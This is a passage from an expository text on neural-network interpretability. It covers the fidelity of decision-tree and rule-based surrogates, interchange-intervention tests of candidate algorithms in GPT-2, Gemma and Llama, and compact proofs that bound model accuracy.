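because a new test there could correct the most disagreements. Craven and Shavlik limited each tree to 15 tests and compared it with the network and with C4.5, a standard method that learns a tree directly from the data:

| | Network's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy | TREPAN's fidelity | TREPAN's tests (average) |
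|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

About ten tests were enough to match the network on 86% to 96% of the test examples. But the remaining disagreements can account for much of the network's advantage over a simple model. On protein-coding DNA, the network beat C4.5 by 3.8 percentage points, and TREPAN kept only 1.1 points of that lead despite its 92.4% fidelity to the network. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) found the same problem in networks that predict numbers. Some simple models with high fidelity to the network predicted the data less accurately than linear models trained directly on the data.

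Craven and Shavlik warned that high fidelity may require very large trees. The example network y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x1 − 0.8·x2) shows why. As before, y reaches 1 only in the triangle x1 ≥ 0.5 + 0.9·x2, which covers 13.9% of the square of inputs. A tree that tests one input at a time has to approximate the triangle's sloping side with a staircase. With an even number of tests n, the best staircase disagrees with the network on 13.9%/(n + 1) of inputs:

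| Tests | 0 | 2 | 4 | 14 | 138 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 86.1% | 95.4% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.9% |

Reducing the errors tenfold therefore takes about ten times as many tests. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) combines fidelity and simplicity in a single objective, which here means minimising

disagreement + λ × (number of tests).

The best staircase has two tests if λ is 1% per test and ten if λ is 0.1%. The data cannot determine λ, because λ expresses how much extra reading a gain in fidelity is worth. Once someone has chosen λ, solvers that find the best small tree for labelled data can also find the best one for a network. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that they only need the network's answers in place of the labels.

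How large the tree must be also depends on which tests it may use. With the test x1 − 0.9·x2 ≥ 0.5, a single test would match the example network exactly. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) compared several kinds of simple model, each fitted to a larger model's outputs around one input. On a diabetes dataset, an ordinary decision tree had an R² (the share of the variation in the outputs that it reproduced) of 0.562. A linear model reached 0.886, and a neural decision tree (a hybrid of a tree and a network) reached 0.920.

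### Precise rules that apply to few inputs

A model with high overall fidelity can contain a weak rule. The two-test staircase predicts that y is at least 1 when x1 ≥ 0.67 and x2 ≤ 0.37. This prediction is right only 87.5% of the time, although the whole tree has a fidelity of 95.4%.

*Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed judging an explanation by its coverage (how often people think they can predict the model from it), its precision (how often they are right) and the effort it takes. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) describes a later method that looks for a rule with high coverage and at least a set precision, usually 95%. The method starts with an empty rule and repeatedly adds the condition that gives the highest estimated precision. For the review "This movie is not bad", it found that the words "not" and "bad" together almost guarantee a positive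 classification. If either word is missing, the rule makes no prediction.

In the example network, the rule that y is below 1 whenever x1 < 0.5 has no exceptions. Extending it to x1 < 0.76 raises coverage from 50% to 76% but lowers precision to just above 95%. Rules for the rarer prediction cover much less. A rule that sets a minimum for x1 and a maximum for x2 can cover at most 6.9% of inputs if it is always right, and 9.8% at 95% precision.

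### Using a different algorithm for different inputs

Builders face the same choices when the simpler model describes a network's internal steps. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to add three numbers x, y and z from 1 to 10, which it learned to do perfectly. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) and interchange interventions to test seven algorithms at every layer. Each algorithm has one intermediate variable, which is either one of the three numbers, the sum of two of them, or the total.

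Up to layer 4, the algorithms with a single number had high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), and by layer 11 only the one with the total did. In the layers between, the algorithms with a single number or a partial sum each fitted only some of the swaps. The partial sum x + y fitted better than the other two partial sums, probably because GPT-2 processes tokens from left to right and can use x, but not z, when it processes y.

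The algorithm with the total had an IIA of 100% at every layer, including those where the network had not yet added anything. It predicts only that the network will give the source's answer after a swap. Copying all the network's information about the three source numbers guarantees this, however the network later adds them. The algorithm is therefore always faithful, but it has no inner structure and doesn't explain how the network adds.

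Pîslar and colleagues' combined model assigns each input to one of the algorithms, using the algorithm with the total for inputs that fit none of the others. They define the strength of a hypothesis as the share of inputs assigned to the other algorithms, which is its coverage at the required interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). To choose the groups, they try swaps between all pairs of the 1,000 possible inputs. For each algorithm, they rank the inputs by the number of successful swaps and add them to a group in that order while the group's IIA stays high enough. They keep the largest group and repeat the process on the remaining inputs.

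At layer 7, the combined models covered more inputs than any of their component algorithms when the required IIA was between 90% and 100%. Combining all the algorithms gave the highest coverage. At a required IIA of 80%, single and combined models covered about the same share of inputs.

The second task, which had 64 possible inputs, was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". At layer 10 and a required IIA of 100%, no single algorithm covered more than 50% of inputs. Combining an algorithm for X with one for "X after its operator" (X or not X, depending on the expression) raised coverage to 75%, and another pair reached 88%. At a required IIA of 80%, every model covered all the inputs.

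Some of these figures are less impressive when compared with a baseline in which the swapped activations have no effect on the output. X is true in 32 of the 64 inputs, and swapping X among them should change nothing, so every swap passes and the baseline covers 50%. "X after its operator" is true in half of the remaining inputs, so an algorithm for that variable covers another 16 and brings the total to 75%. The reported 75% is therefore no better than the baseline. The 88% is stronger evidence, because the baseline reaches only 75% for that pair of algorithms. A required IIA of 80% is also undemanding, since the baseline scores about 75% across all pairs of inputs. Addition is a harder test, because only 10% of its inputs share any one value of x.

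Strength is also based on individual inputs, although each swap involves a pair. If one group contains 50% of the inputs and another 25%, only about 31% of all pairs lie within a group. The method does not test swaps between groups, so the combined model is untested on the other 69%.

### Finding the inputs that an algorithm fits

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) train a classifier to recognise the inputs that an algorithm fits, because a list of inputs explains little unless we know what they have in common. They first draw a graph in which each node is an input that the network answers correctly. An edge joins two inputs if swaps in both directions give the predicted result. If edges join every pair in a group, the algorithm fits that group perfectly. Finding the largest such group is NP-hard, so they build groups greedily from ten well-connected inputs and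 let up to 2% of the pairs fail.

They first tried this on GPT-2 small, trained to compute "(a and b) or c". Starting with only the final answer as a variable, they found a direction with an IIA of 78%. The graph split into two groups, one where "a and b" was always false and one where it was always true. This suggested "a and b" as a missing variable, and repeating the process on that variable revealed the variable "a". The result supports this formula over its equivalent from the previous section, "(a or c) and (b or c)".

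A second experiment gave Gemma-2-2B ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer" and asked who had filled a particular container. It tested the hypothesis that the model stores the position of the relevant sentence and then looks up the person named there. Only 24% of pairs among the 512 prompts were interchangeable. The largest group of interchangeable prompts consisted mainly of questions about the first three sentences and the last one, so the hypothesis holds near the ends of the list but not in the middle. Earlier researchers had found this pattern by hand.

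Selecting prompts by these four positions gave an IIA of 90%. Selecting them with a classifier gave 98%. The classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a few active features from a large set. These tests are demanding because most swaps between the four positions should change the answer. But if all ten positions are equally common, the four cover only 40% of prompts and 16% of pairs. The classifier's higher IIA is a clear improvement only if it selects at least as many prompts.

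The third experiment looked for a part of Llama-3.1-8B's internal state that represents the language spoken in a city, separately from its country or continent. Overall IIA was 14.3%, but Li and colleagues found one group of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of about 98%. These high scores don't show that the account works for English and Spanish, because a swap between two English-speaking cities replaces English with English, and swapping activations that have no effect would also pass the test. Li and colleagues rightly treat the result as a failure of the alignment, because swaps between languages usually did not work.

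### Choosing the region after seeing the results

The 98% figure is also partly a product of the method, which stops adding inputs to a group when more than 2% of its pairs would fail, so any group chosen this way has a high IIA. The informative results are the group's size, what its members share and whether the account still works on new inputs.

A large group is unlikely to arise by chance. If each pair of 512 inputs had an independent 24% chance of passing, the largest group in which every pair passed would have only seven or eight members. A greater danger is a group in which no swap should change the answer, because such a group can be large and testing on new inputs does not expose it. In the language experiment, a classifier predicted the groups of unseen cities with 90% accuracy, even though the groups revealed little about how the model stores languages. Counting only the swaps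 that should change the answer would remove this problem.

The sample-size formula from the first section applies here only if the researcher fixes the classifier and then draws the pairs independently. Testing every pair among 100 prompts gives 4,950 results, but each prompt appears in 99 pairs, so the results provide much less evidence than 4,950 independent pairs would.

### Shorter proofs from better explanations

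A proof that covers every input avoids the need to choose a region of inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes a lot of computation, while a bound of 0% takes none. A good explanation should give a bound close to the true accuracy with much less computation than running every input. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a test of both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation.

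Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each with a single attention head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs. They found that the attention a number receives grows about 3.4 times each time the number increases by 1, and that the head copies the number it attends to most. They then wrote proofs that used more or less of this explanation:

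| What the proof checks | Operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2^47 (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Pairs of numbers, with the worst case for the rest | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, with simplified matrices for attention and for the direct path from input to output | 2^21 | 61.0% |

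The second proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. For the input (5, 12, 60, 30), it checks inputs that have the same largest number, 60, the same last number, 30, and at most one other value. If the network answers all the relevant inputs correctly, it also answers correctly when 5 and 12 appear together. This reduces the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowers the bound by less than five percentage points.

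The third proof needs a sixteenth of the computation of the second but loses another 25 points. The loss arises because the proof, like interval bounds, takes the worst case of several parts separately, even when those cases cannot occur together. Gross and colleagues recover some of the loss by adding one part's average to another part before taking the minimum. Without this step, the proved accuracy falls from 70.2% to 34.9%, while the amount of computation stays about the same.

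Bounds also depended on how well the explanation fitted each network. Among proofs that required a similar number of computer operations, those that simplified the attention matrix gave better bounds for networks whose attention was closer to the simplified form. However, a person cannot read a proof with 34 million operations.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs to compare rival explanations. They trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects, a task with 14,400 inputs. For each network, they built an idealised version that exactly follows their explanation of it. An input counts as proved if the idealised network scores the right answer above every other answer by more than its scores can differ from the original network's.

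Using their explanation, Wu and colleagues proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to run every input. With an earlier explanation, the proven lower bound was 0% for every network. Intervention experiments had not revealed this weakness, and Wu and colleagues got similar results from the same interventions on a network that the earlier explanation could not describe. Their own explanation also gave a bound of 0% for about half the networks, many of which turned out to depart from it. They caution that a failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the proof may have used looser bounds than necessary.

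### The error that an explanation leaves over

The bounds are loose mainly because a proof must allow for the worst case in anything the explanation leaves out. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues measured this effect in a transformer that adds numbers modulo 59 (*Modular addition without black-boxes*, 2024). They explained its nonlinear layer as an approximate integral, in which each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under a curve. When they ran every input, the layer differed from the exact integral by only 3% to 5%, but the compact proof could guarantee only that the difference was at most 48% to 70%. In the real network, overlaps between the rectangles partly cancel nearby gaps, but the researchers knew no computationally efficient way to calculate by how much.

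The error a proof must allow for grows when it combines several approximations. Gross and colleagues separately simplified three of the matrices used in attention. Each simplification introduced only a small error, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting bound useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

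The problem gets worse with depth. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) bounds the error after each layer by

K × (error before the layer) + (new error in the layer),

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound after ten layers is 10.23, about a thousand times the error from a single layer.

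The paper also proposes a way to avoid writing each proof by hand. A crosscoder is a network trained to reconstruct the activations of several layers from one shared list of hidden features. In principle, the same procedure could turn any crosscoder into a proof about the model it describes. On a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, this procedure gave useful bounds for single nonlinear layers but not for the whole model.

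One reason is that several features usually affect the same neuron, so a proof that follows only the strongest one leaves a large error. On average, the strongest feature accounted for 30% of the total size of the features' contributions to a neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid these overlaps raised this share to 80% but increased reconstruction error by about 20%. In one middle layer, a crosscoder trained with a milder penalty kept 63% of its performance when only the strongest feature at each neuron remained, while an ordinary crosscoder kept 10%.

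Gross and colleagues suggest estimating how the leftover errors typically combine instead of assuming the worst case. This could give much tighter estimates for large models, but those estimates would no longer be proofs.
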